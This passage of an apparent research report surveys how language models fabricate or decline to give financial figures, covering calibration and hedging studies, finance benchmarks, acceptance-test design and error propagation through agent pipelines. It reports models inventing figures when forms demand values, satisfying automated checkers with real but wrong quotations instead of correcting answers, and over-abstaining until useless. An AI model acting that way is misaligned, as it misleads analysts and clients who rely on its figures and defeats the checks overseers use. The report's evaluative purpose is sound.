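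The percentage also depends on whose answer the prompt says it is. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated four options, only one of which could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, they totaled between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented the answer as the user's. A firm may get a less inflated number by presenting the answer as someone else's.

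Models seem to express uncertainty better in words than in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), when a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed in order by repeated samples, hedges and stated numbers.

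Confidence percentages that are too high can still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in mathematics. The estimates were far too high, but they distinguished the conjectures it resolved from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.714. Software can recalibrate such estimates before applying a threshold, but an analyst who reads "98% confident" will probably take it literally.

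### What "likely" means to a reader

Even a well-chosen hedge can mislead, because words such as "likely" have no agreed range of probabilities. Readers infer one from context and habit. Suppose two analysts each want to be 75% sure of a figure before using it. If one reads "likely" as 60% and the other as 85%, only the first will check the figure.

Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability that each hedged answer conveyed. Seven to ten people judged 80 answers in each language. The English speakers' ranges ran from 39% to 61% on average, so a single phrase typically covered 23 points for a single reader. Readers also disagreed with one another, and some of their ranges did not overlap. The true disagreement may be larger, because the study excluded people whose readings of very strong or very weak phrases were far from what the researchers expected.

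Readers' interpretations of hedges also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the least certain answers than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most certain answers. The phrases differed between languages, which may explain some of this variation, but a translated hedge still may not keep its meaning.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those with "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases could be due to chance.

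### Do readers act on doubt?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether readers use expressed doubts with 404 crowdworkers in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of those groups, the system hedged a random half of its answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw general ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

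| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the system and improved their accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People in the first-person group were also more likely to search the internet when the system hedged, 34% of the time compared with 23%. But the hedges did not eliminate overreliance, and people with no AI had the highest accuracy, partly because the system was wrong half the time, which would be unusual for a current model.

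In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' normal explanations, readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

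In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths and with three levels of expressed confidence. They trusted explanations more as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. Readers of financial reports may likewise trust a fabricated margin more when it comes with a full paragraph of plausible commentary.

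The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. An analyst with the filing open can look for the right answer, so a model that expresses doubt should also name the part of the filing to check.

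Newer experiments suggest that the format of an uncertainty cue can make it useless or even harmful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect errors. A more structured format, which showed uncertainty about relations, led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the cues instead of checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly less confident in their own decisions when the AI was uncertain, rating their confidence at 5.5 to 5.7 out of 7, compared with about 5.9 when it was certain.

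Participants in Kim's and Steyvers' studies were mostly lay people answering questions outside their expertise. Professionals may use hedges better because they can check the answer, but radiologists have followed wrong AI ratings despite their expertise. A firm therefore needs evidence of how its own analysts use hedges.

### Does hedging make people distrust right answers?

Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

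| | AI right: unhedged → hedged | AI wrong: unhedged → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| General hedges | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered readers' decision accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If q is the chance that the AI is wrong, the hedge helps when 8.4q > 3.0(1 − q), or when q is above 26%. For general hedges, the threshold is 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why indiscriminate hedging fails. If a model is right 95% of the time, adding a first-person hedge to 100 random answers would lose about three right decisions and gain fewer than one. Adding it only to answers with at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong would still help.

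First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, but general hedges did not. Neither kind changed how trustworthy people said the system was. The hedges were random, so people had little reason to value them. Hedges that usually pointed to real errors might earn trust over time, but a single session of eight questions was too short to test this.

### Words, percentages and ranges

The format for a financial estimate should show the analyst how likely the figure is to be wrong and how large the error might be.

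| Format | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "Probably about 14%" | Easy to read, with room for a reason | Readers assign different probabilities |
| Percentage | "14%, with 70% confidence" | Precise, and easy to test against results | Often inflated, and unclear whether 14.4% would count as right |
| Range | "12% to 16%, with 80% confidence" | Shows the size of a likely error | Can be too narrow, or too wide to be useful |

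A range suits a forecast or an estimate best. An evaluator can test ranges given at 80% confidence by checking whether about 80 out of 100 contain the true figure. The evaluator should also record how wide they are, since a range of 0% to 100% would always pass. But Kim's and Steyvers' experiments tested only uncertainty expressed in words, and Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical and visual displays of uncertainty, so the firm should check that its analysts understand the ranges.

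When a figure should come straight from a filing but an input is missing, the model should name the missing input rather than give a range. If the page with operating expenses is missing, a margin of "12% to 16%" makes the missing data look like ordinary forecasting error. If the analyst still wants an estimate, the model should state its assumption: "Operating expenses are missing. If they were the same share of revenue as last year, the margin would be about 14%."

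### Testing the wording before deployment

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a piece of design guidance, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users. Such a test should record the following for each figure:

- the exact wording the analyst saw, and how likely analysts think a figure with that wording is to be right
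- the model's confidence from repeated samples, and whether the figure was right
- whether the analyst accepted, checked or changed the figure, and how long this took
- whether the analyst's final figure was right.

Suppose analysts review 1,000 figures, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Figures | Wrong | Checked by analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 150 | 60 | 45 |
| Not hedged | 850 | 40 | 170 |

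The model's hedges are a good guide to its errors, because 40% of the hedged figures are wrong, compared with about 5% of the others. The analysts make little use of this, checking 30% of the hedged figures and 20% of the rest. If wrong figures are as likely to get checked as right ones within each group, their 215 checks cover 26 errors, 18 in hedged figures and 8 in the rest. Checking only the 150 hedged figures would have covered 60 errors. The firm should change how it displays the hedges, or require a check on every hedged figure, before it spends money on a better-calibrated model.

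The test also needs two comparison groups. One should see the same figures without hedges, to show whether the hedges change anything. The other should see the same hedges attached to random figures. If this second group does as well as people who see the original hedges, the benefit comes from making people more careful in general, not from where the hedges are placed.

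## Do general tests predict behaviour in financial analysis?

A model's abstention rate on a general test is a poor guide to how often it will invent figures in financial work. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained on 66% of the AbstentionBench questions it should have declined. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) asked the same model for figures that were missing from pages of company filings, and it declined 88% of the time. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked it about the public reaction to social media posts without showing it any replies. It declined 5% of the time when answering in prose and never when filling in a form, even though the form let it leave fields empty or enter "insufficient evidence".

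The table shows how often five models declined to give information they did not have. It includes Dilmegani's earnings-call test from *HALC-Bench*.

| Model | Filing pages | Earnings calls | Posts, in prose | Posts, form with a way to decline | Posts, form without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | n/a | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 93% | n/a | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | n/a | 98% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
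| Claude Opus 4.8 | n/a | 81% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | n/a | 73% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

Phi-4 had to return structured data in both the filing test and the form tests, and it could decline in the filing test and one of the form tests. Its rate still fell from 93% to 2%. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.8 on earnings calls but much worse on the form that left no way to decline, so a ranking from one test can be wrong for another.

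Results carry over better between similar tasks. For example, *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour when asked about invented concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour with rare real ones. A test of short factual questions, such as AA-Omniscience, is therefore probably more useful for choosing a model that will answer from memory than one that will read filings.

### Long documents

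A model has to search a document properly before it can determine that a figure is missing. The University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind* describes a test with 2,878 questions about 480 annual reports. The models were good at interpreting information but poor at finding it. A model that misses the right page has no more to work with than if the page had been deleted, and it may invent the figure even though the filing is complete.

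*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak et al., 2025) introduced FailSafeQA, which tests how models respond when something is wrong with the question or the document. It has 220 cases based on US annual reports, most of them longer than 16,000 tokens. The researchers asked each question in four ways: normally, with spelling mistakes, in the clipped style of a web search, and without financial terms. They also added scanning errors to the document, left it out, or replaced it with an irrelevant one. The model should decline to answer only when the document is missing or irrelevant.

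A grading model scored each reply from 1 to 6, and a score of 4 or more was a pass. Robustness is the share of cases in which a model passed every answerable version. Context grounding is the share of cases with a missing or irrelevant document in which the model properly declined to answer. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most robust of the 24 models, at 90%, but its context grounding was only 59%, and it fabricated information in the other 41% of those cases. Palmyra-Fin, a finance model, had the best context grounding, at 80%, and was 83% robust. Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin.

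They combine the two measures as

(1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R),

where a β below 1 gives more weight to declining. With β at 1, o3-mini scores 0.71 and Palmyra-Fin 0.81. A bank should look at the two rates separately, because the combined score hides which kind of failure it would be accepting.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones can do much better. HALC-Bench, updated in August 2026, presents 204 claims about metrics that a company never discussed on its earnings call. One claim gives DocuSign's carbon emissions as 8,700 metric tons. The input is up to a million tokens long and includes the call among other documents, which often discuss similar metrics for other companies. The correct reply is always "not mentioned". GPT-5.5 gave that reply 98% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 33%. Claude Fable 5 was right every time, although it searched a file with tools while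 the other models read the whole input.

A model that replied "not mentioned" to everything would also get a perfect score on HALC-Bench, so the test can't detect over-abstention. Neither test covers the common case where a filing has most of what the analyst needs but lacks one input.

### Figures, units and periods

Nandula's test, Filing-Evidence, comes closer to that case. It has 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings from 45 large US companies. For each question, the model is given three pages and must either return the figure, its scale, the page number and a quotation containing the figure, or answer "not found". Software checks that the quotation is on the page and contains the figure. In 125 of the questions, the figure is missing from all three pages.

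The table shows five of the ten open models in the main comparison, which have 7 to 21 billion parameters.

| Model | Right, of 875 answerable questions | Wrong but passed every check | Declined, of 125 with no figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 124 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 112 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 117 | 97 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 105 | 125 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 70 | 121 |

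Nemotron declined every question it should have but answered fewer than half of the others correctly. OLMo-3-7B also looks safe if one counts only abstentions, but it answered about 150 of 875 questions correctly. A firm that chose a model by abstention rate alone could end up with a cautious one that gives too few correct answers to be much use.

Of the wrong answers that passed every check, 57% had the wrong scale or unit and 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The line had four figures, and Qwen3.5-9B returned −2,874 instead of 3,145. Abstention would not have helped, because the right figure was on the page and nothing suggested that information was missing.

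The checks also missed most invented answers. Across the ten models, 82 replies to the unanswerable questions were something other than "not found", and 73 of them passed the checks. The models had quoted real text containing a real number, but not the one requested.

Letting a model try again after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and for four models it significantly increased that number. Nandula suggests that a model may find a line that satisfies the checker instead of correcting its answer. A firm that adds automatic retries should count the wrong answers that pass before and after the change.

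### Missing assumptions and incomplete client data

Many financial questions depend on an unstated assumption. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) took exam-style questions in English and Chinese and removed something needed for a unique answer, such as the valuation method or the accounting standard. In one version, they replaced the original answer with "none of the above" and checked whether the model's explanation identified what was missing.

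On 367 English questions, the open model GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" 89% of the time but identified the missing condition only 21% of the time. For XuanYuan3-70B, a finance model, the figures were 85% and 8%. Fin-R1-7B, a much smaller model trained for financial reasoning, identified the missing condition most often, at 42.5%. Training on financial material alone is therefore not enough to make a model good at identifying missing conditions. The test is also easier than an analyst's open question, because a model can reach "none of the above" by rejecting the other options.

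Client data is often vague as well as incomplete. *InvestorNerd* (2026) describes a system that writes financial reports from a questionnaire in which clients select ranges for their income and expenses. For one couple, the system used the midpoints, $225,000 and $175,000, to illustrate an annual surplus of about $50,000. It stated this assumption, so the surplus was not fabricated. But if each range was $50,000 wide, the true surplus could have been anything from zero to $100,000. An adviser would need that range of possible surpluses, or the actual figures, before recommending how much to invest.

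Asking the client a question is better than having the model guess how much to trust the client's answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines advice based on clients' answers about risk, which can vary even when the client has not changed. A note in the prompt meant to steady the advice also halved the model's response to a change that the client had confirmed, but one clarifying question preserved the full response. A test with client data should therefore accept a relevant question as a good reply, then supply the answer and check whether the advice changes as it should.

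### Pressure to finish the report

General tests usually consist of questions and accept any reply, but an analyst may ask for a completed table or a paragraph for a meeting. In FailSafeQA, 17% of the cases required a piece of writing instead of an answer. Models were more likely to fabricate details in these cases when the document was absent or irrelevant.

Forms can have a stronger effect. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 fabricated the public reaction in one of 40 prose replies, but in all 40 when a form required a value in each field. When it filled in support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, it also chose a mood for the customer in all 20 cases, but where the form required a quotation, it wrote that none was available. A model can write this in a text field, but not where it must enter a number or choose from a fixed list of moods.

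Instructions did not reliably prevent fabrication. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested. Fabrication also varied by subject. With the required form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the public's reaction in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's complaint. These trials show a risk worth testing for in finance, but none of them used filings, so the rates there may differ.

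A request for advice can also make models less cautious about inferring causes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. In one scenario, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, a difference that their size or industry might have explained. Each model answered every scenario ten times under each of two prompts.

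When asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship, the models gave a specific reason for doubt in 92% to 100% of replies, depending on the model. When asked for management advice, they did so in only 7% to 18%. Most of those replies came from a single scenario with the question "How should we judge this?" The other five scenarios called for a recommendation or a way to justify one, and only 1 of 200 replies to them included a specific reason for doubt. When asked in a follow-up to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the models gave reasons for doubt in 71% to 100% of the cases where they had not done so at first.

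This finding applies most directly to the commentary in a financial report. A model asked to explain a higher margin to an investment committee may credit a new pricing system even though raw material costs also fell. The study is weaker evidence about how models handle missing figures, because its scenarios concerned the adoption of AI and every model had the data needed to identify the problem. The academic prompt also explicitly asked for causal scrutiny, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, a firm should test a model with the requests its analysts make, such as "write the margin paragraph for the credit committee", and not only with questions like "is there enough information to explain the margin?"

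### Tests that measure something else

Some well-known results in finance measure accuracy and provide little information about abstention. In September 2026, the company Saturn published a test of 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. It asked each question five times. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average. The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time. On hard questions, which involved several interacting tax rules and precise figures, the average failure rate was 88%.

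A reply passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so many failures were omissions. Missing figures, limits or deadlines made up 18.4% of failures, and other incomplete answers made up 37.1%. Invented rules made up 6.1%, or about 3.5% of all replies. The headline failure rate of 57% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots fabricate financial information. A model that asked for the client's income before answering could fail in the same way as one that guessed it. Saturn sells AI to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable.

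AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* lists another test of correctness, BigFinanceBench, which has 928 research questions. In August 2026, the leading model scored 53.4% on final answers. Such scores help a firm judge how much work a tool can do, but not whether it will decline work it can't do.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid numbers in the management discussion of S&P 500 companies' annual reports and asked models to restore them from the tables and nearby text. The main set has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. Some can be copied from one cell, while others require a calculation such as a yearly change or a gross margin. Even leading models often gave wrong numbers, especially for the more complex calculations.

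Every number in FAITH can be worked out from the context, so declining to answer is never correct. In a pilot, financial experts judged that only 300 of 1,124 numbers could be worked out this way, and the researchers dropped the rest. A firm that built a similar test from its own reports could keep the numbers that can't be worked out and use them to measure abstention.

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests a different skill, spotting someone else's false answer. It paired questions about filings with correct and false answers and surrounded the relevant passage with up to 30,000 tokens of text. A model then had to judge whether an answer was faithful to the filing. The test is useful for choosing an automatic checker, but a model that spots false answers may still produce them.

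Answer length, which has nothing to do with finance, is also a clue to which of PHANTOM's answers are false. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 pairs and found that false answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Every false answer had at least 28 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. A program that marked every answer of 28 words or more as false would be right at least 75% of the time without reading the filing. Their own detector was right 96% of the time, but it was instructed to compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank would not have.

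| Test | Material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA | Annual reports, absent or irrelevant documents | Abstention and correctness |
| Filing-Evidence | Three pages from a filing | Abstention and correctness |
| HALC-Bench | Earnings calls | Abstention, but not over-abstention |
| RealFin | Exam questions with missing conditions | Choosing "none of the above" and explaining why |
| Saturn's test | Personal finance questions | Correctness and completeness |
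| BigFinanceBench | Research questions | Correctness |
| FAITH | Hidden numbers in annual reports | Correctness |
| PHANTOM | Correct and false answers about filings | Detection of false answers |

### An acceptance test for one task

Since none of these tests matches a particular firm's work, the firm needs an acceptance test, which a tool has to pass before analysts rely on it. A bank that wants a tool to report operating income and operating margin, for example, should draw filings at random from those its analysts handle, keep a complete copy of each, and make a second copy with something removed. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a study of language puzzles, builds its pairs the same way, with a single deletion separating each unanswerable puzzle from a solvable one.

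The bank should write down the expected reply before running the tool. The table uses the earlier filing with revenue of $840 million, cost of sales of $504 million and operating expenses of $217 million.

| Version of the filing | Expected reply | Main failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $119 million and 14.2% | "Not found" (over-abstention) |
| Operating income deleted, costs left in | $119 million and 14.2%, calculated from the costs | "Not found" (over-abstention) |
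| Operating income and operating expenses deleted | Neither figure, with the missing inputs named | Any operating income or margin (fabrication) |
| This year's column deleted | Neither figure for this year | Last year's figures given as this year's (fabrication) |
| "In millions" deleted everywhere | 14.2%, with the unit of operating income unknown | "$119 million" with no warning (fabrication) |

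The second version checks whether the tool can still calculate a figure that the filing does not state directly. The last version is easy to mislabel because operating income depends on the unit but the margin does not. After seeing the results of Filing-Evidence, Nandula found 30 supposedly answerable questions whose page did not state the unit.

Someone should check the answer key against the filings, because published keys contain errors. The Agentic Analyst, in *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, found problems in 12% of BigFinanceBench's public questions, including reference answers that contradicted their own inputs. If 12% of the bank's questions had similar problems, it could not tell whether a tool fabricated 1% of the time. Models can help with labelling. In FAITH's pilot, when three models agreed that a number could not be worked out, the experts agreed in 626 of 627 cases.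 A person should still confirm each deletion, because the deleted figure may appear elsewhere in the filing.

Software can grade the figures if the bank sets a fixed tolerance. FAITH's method is too loose for a margin because it rounds both numbers to the coarser precision of the two, so an answer of "10%" would match 14.2%, which rounds to 10%. People should read the replies to the incomplete filings. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as checkers of Korean financial conversations, and all of them were weakest at judging whether an abstention was justified.

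The bank should report three rates and set a limit for each:

- fabrications, as a share of incomplete filings
- unnecessary abstentions, as a share of filings that contain enough information
- wrong figures, also as a share of filings that contain enough information.

The test should score fabrications separately, because a single score would let correct answers elsewhere offset them. It should also use the same prompt, search system and output form as the finished tool, because Usman's results show that changing only the form can take a model from almost never fabricating to fabricating constantly.

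### The pass mark and the number of cases

Supervisors do not set a pass mark, so the bank has to derive one from the cost of errors. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 filings it processes each year lack a necessary input. If a fabricated margin that reaches a decision costs $20,000 on average, and the bank will accept expected losses of $100,000 a year, it can tolerate five such errors, or 1% of the incomplete filings. If reviewers would catch 60% of the fabrications before a decision, the limit could rise to 2.5%.

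If an analyst needs 15 minutes to resolve each unnecessary abstention, a 10% rate on the 9,500 complete filings would take up about 240 hours of staff time a year. The bank can compare that with the time the tool saves.

Testing a 1% limit takes more cases than one might expect. If the true fabrication rate is p, the chance of seeing no fabrication in 300 independent cases is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A tool that fabricates in 1% of incomplete filings has a 4.9% chance of producing no fabrications in 300 of them. A clean result in 300 cases therefore rules out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a tool that fabricates in one of every 200 would still pass 22% of the time. For other sample sizes, the highest rate consistent with a clean result at the same confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Nemotron's 125 correct abstentions out of 125 are consistent with a true failure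 rate of up to about 2.4%.

Requiring zero fabrications also means that some good tools will fail by chance. The bank can allow one or two fabrications if it tests more filings. Meeting the standard in any row below gives 95% confidence that the true fabrication rate is at most 1%.

| Fabrications allowed | Incomplete filings needed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
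| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

These numbers assume independent cases. HALC-Bench's 204 questions come from only 14 earnings calls. If the questions were independent, Claude Fable 5's perfect score would put an upper limit of about 1.5% on its failure rate. If a model tends to get all the questions about a given call right or all of them wrong, the evidence is closer to what 14 independent cases would provide, and the limit could be as high as 19%. A bank should therefore use 300 different filings, from as many companies as possible, instead of making ten deletions in each of 30.

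Repeated runs do not add independent cases either. Running 60 filings five times gives 300 replies, but if the tool responds to each filing the same way every time, finding no fabrications only supports an upper limit of about 5% on the fabrication rate. Repeats are still useful because they reveal filings on which the tool declines in one run and fabricates in another. The bank could run all 300 filings five times and count a filing as failed if any run contains a fabrication. This test is stricter than a single run, and finding no failures would still support the 1% limit.

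The limit holds only for filings like those in the test and for a tool that the bank did not adjust to pass that test. If developers rewrite the prompt after each failure and rerun the same 300 filings, they will eventually get a clean result even if the tool still fabricates on other filings. They should use one set of filings for development and another for the final test. If the tool fails the final test, they should test the next version on new filings.

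## What happens to a fabricated figure in an automated workflow?

An acceptance test shows how one tool behaves on its own. In an automated workflow, the tool's output goes to other programs and models that may never receive the filing. A fabricated figure can then change a decision several steps later.

### Tracing one number

Suppose a company's operating income is $40 million, but the page that states it is missing from the file. An extraction model fills the gap with $60 million.

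| Step | Output | How the doubt gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | $60 million, with a note calling it an estimate | The form requires a number, so the model can't leave the field empty |
| Valuation | 10 × $60 million = $600 million | The formula reads the number and ignores the note |
| Summary | "Operating income was $60 million" | The model drops the note to save space |
| Recommendation | Buy | The model treats the summary as its source |
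| Review | Approved | The reviewer checks that the text matches the table but has no filing |

The correct valuation is $400 million, so $600 million is 50% too high. The error in the share value can be larger. If the company has net debt of $200 million, its shares are worth 400 − 200 = $200 million, but the workflow values them at $400 million, twice as much. If the market values them at $300 million, the workflow recommends buying shares that the analyst should sell.

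Any of the first three steps could have preserved the doubt. Once the summary has dropped the note, nobody can tell the estimate from a reported figure without opening the filing. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) proposes an automatic warning when a step receives a low-confidence input and produces a high-confidence output without going back to check. That would catch the summary in this example, but only because the extraction model noted that the figure was an estimate. Passing on doubt can also protect later steps. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested teams of trading agents on fabricated news. Some teams filtered it out because the trader saw a hedged assessment instead of the original item.

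### Five steps at 2% each

Later steps can also introduce fabrications of their own. If each of five steps has an independent 2% chance of adding one without flagging it, the share of runs with at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

With 20 steps it would be 33%. To keep a five-step workflow at 2% overall, each step would need a rate of about 0.4%.

The 9.6% figure may be an overestimate, because the steps often use the same model and documents and are therefore unlikely to fail independently. In the extreme case, all five steps fail on the same 2% of filings, so only 2% of runs contain a fabrication, though each of those runs contains five.

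A check by a second model catches fewer fabrications when both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second model extracts each figure again, and the workflow accepts a figure only if the two models agree. If the first model fabricates 2% of figures and the second produces the same false figure in 2% of those cases, the workflow accepts a fabrication 0.04% of the time. If the second produces the same false figure in half of those cases, the rate is 1%, or 25 times as high.

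Errors can also build up when a model works on the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on editing tasks from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe.

### Why a second model may not help

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models agree when both are wrong on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If they chose wrong options at random, they would agree a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially more often, and two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

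Having several models vote does not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

An invented operating income is a numerical guess, and separate guesses at the same number also tend to err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.37 to 0.60 for two different models and 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model. A second model is therefore a better check than a second answer from the first, but both models may still guess too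 high.

Multiple-choice tests can hide how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that they almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question. When the answer options were removed, there were some questions that no model got right. On such open-ended tasks, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlation between pairs of models predicted. Extracting a figure from a filing is also open-ended, so a multiple-choice test may make voting look safer than it is.

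Shared inputs are a separate problem. If a page is missing from the file that two models receive, neither can read it, however different the models are.

### Errors planted in a financial workflow

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traced false figures through a workflow much like the one above. One model extracted figures from company filings, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a narrative, and a fourth reviewed it for internal consistency. Only the first model saw the filings. The researchers altered 346 of the figures it extracted across 140 tasks, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

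In their example, Boeing's cost of sales becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second model calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure. The third attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the fourth approves the reasoning, so the report contains a false explanation as well as a false number.

Errors became harder to detect as they moved through the workflow. When GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, it caught 72% of the planted errors right after extraction but only 51% in the final report. Some of the difference may come from false figures that dropped out of the text before the final report. Dollar amounts were harder to catch than percentages, because a cost that is 15% too high can still look normal for a large company.

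The researchers then added software that compared figures with reference values, either once at the end or after each of the first three steps.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment exaggerates the effect of timing because the final check could detect errors but could not correct them or stop the report, so it could not reduce the share of errors that survived. A bank that held back every report that failed a final check would do better than 58.4%.

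They also estimate that 89.3% of errors get past a check placed just before the review, because that check caught only 10.7% of the original errors. But earlier checks had already removed about three-quarters of the errors, so this one caught roughly two-fifths of those that remained. Late checks are weaker than early ones, but by less than the paper implies.

The three checks also tended to catch the same errors. The first caught 75.4% of them on its own, and all three together caught 76.9%. If they had worked independently at their individual rates, they would have caught 89%. This favours putting the most effort into the first check, as Singh and Pawar recommend.

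In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the false figure disappeared but the correct one did not replace it. The grader that scored quality judged only internal consistency, so it could penalise a report for the resulting gap but not for a false figure that fitted the rest of the text. A firm that chose a workflow by quality score would choose the one with the final check, in which four-fifths of reports contained a planted error.

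These experiments ran the workflow on older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planted errors also replaced real figures, so the software had a correct value to compare them with. When a model fabricates a figure that the filing omits, a check can show only that the figure has no source.

### When more agents help

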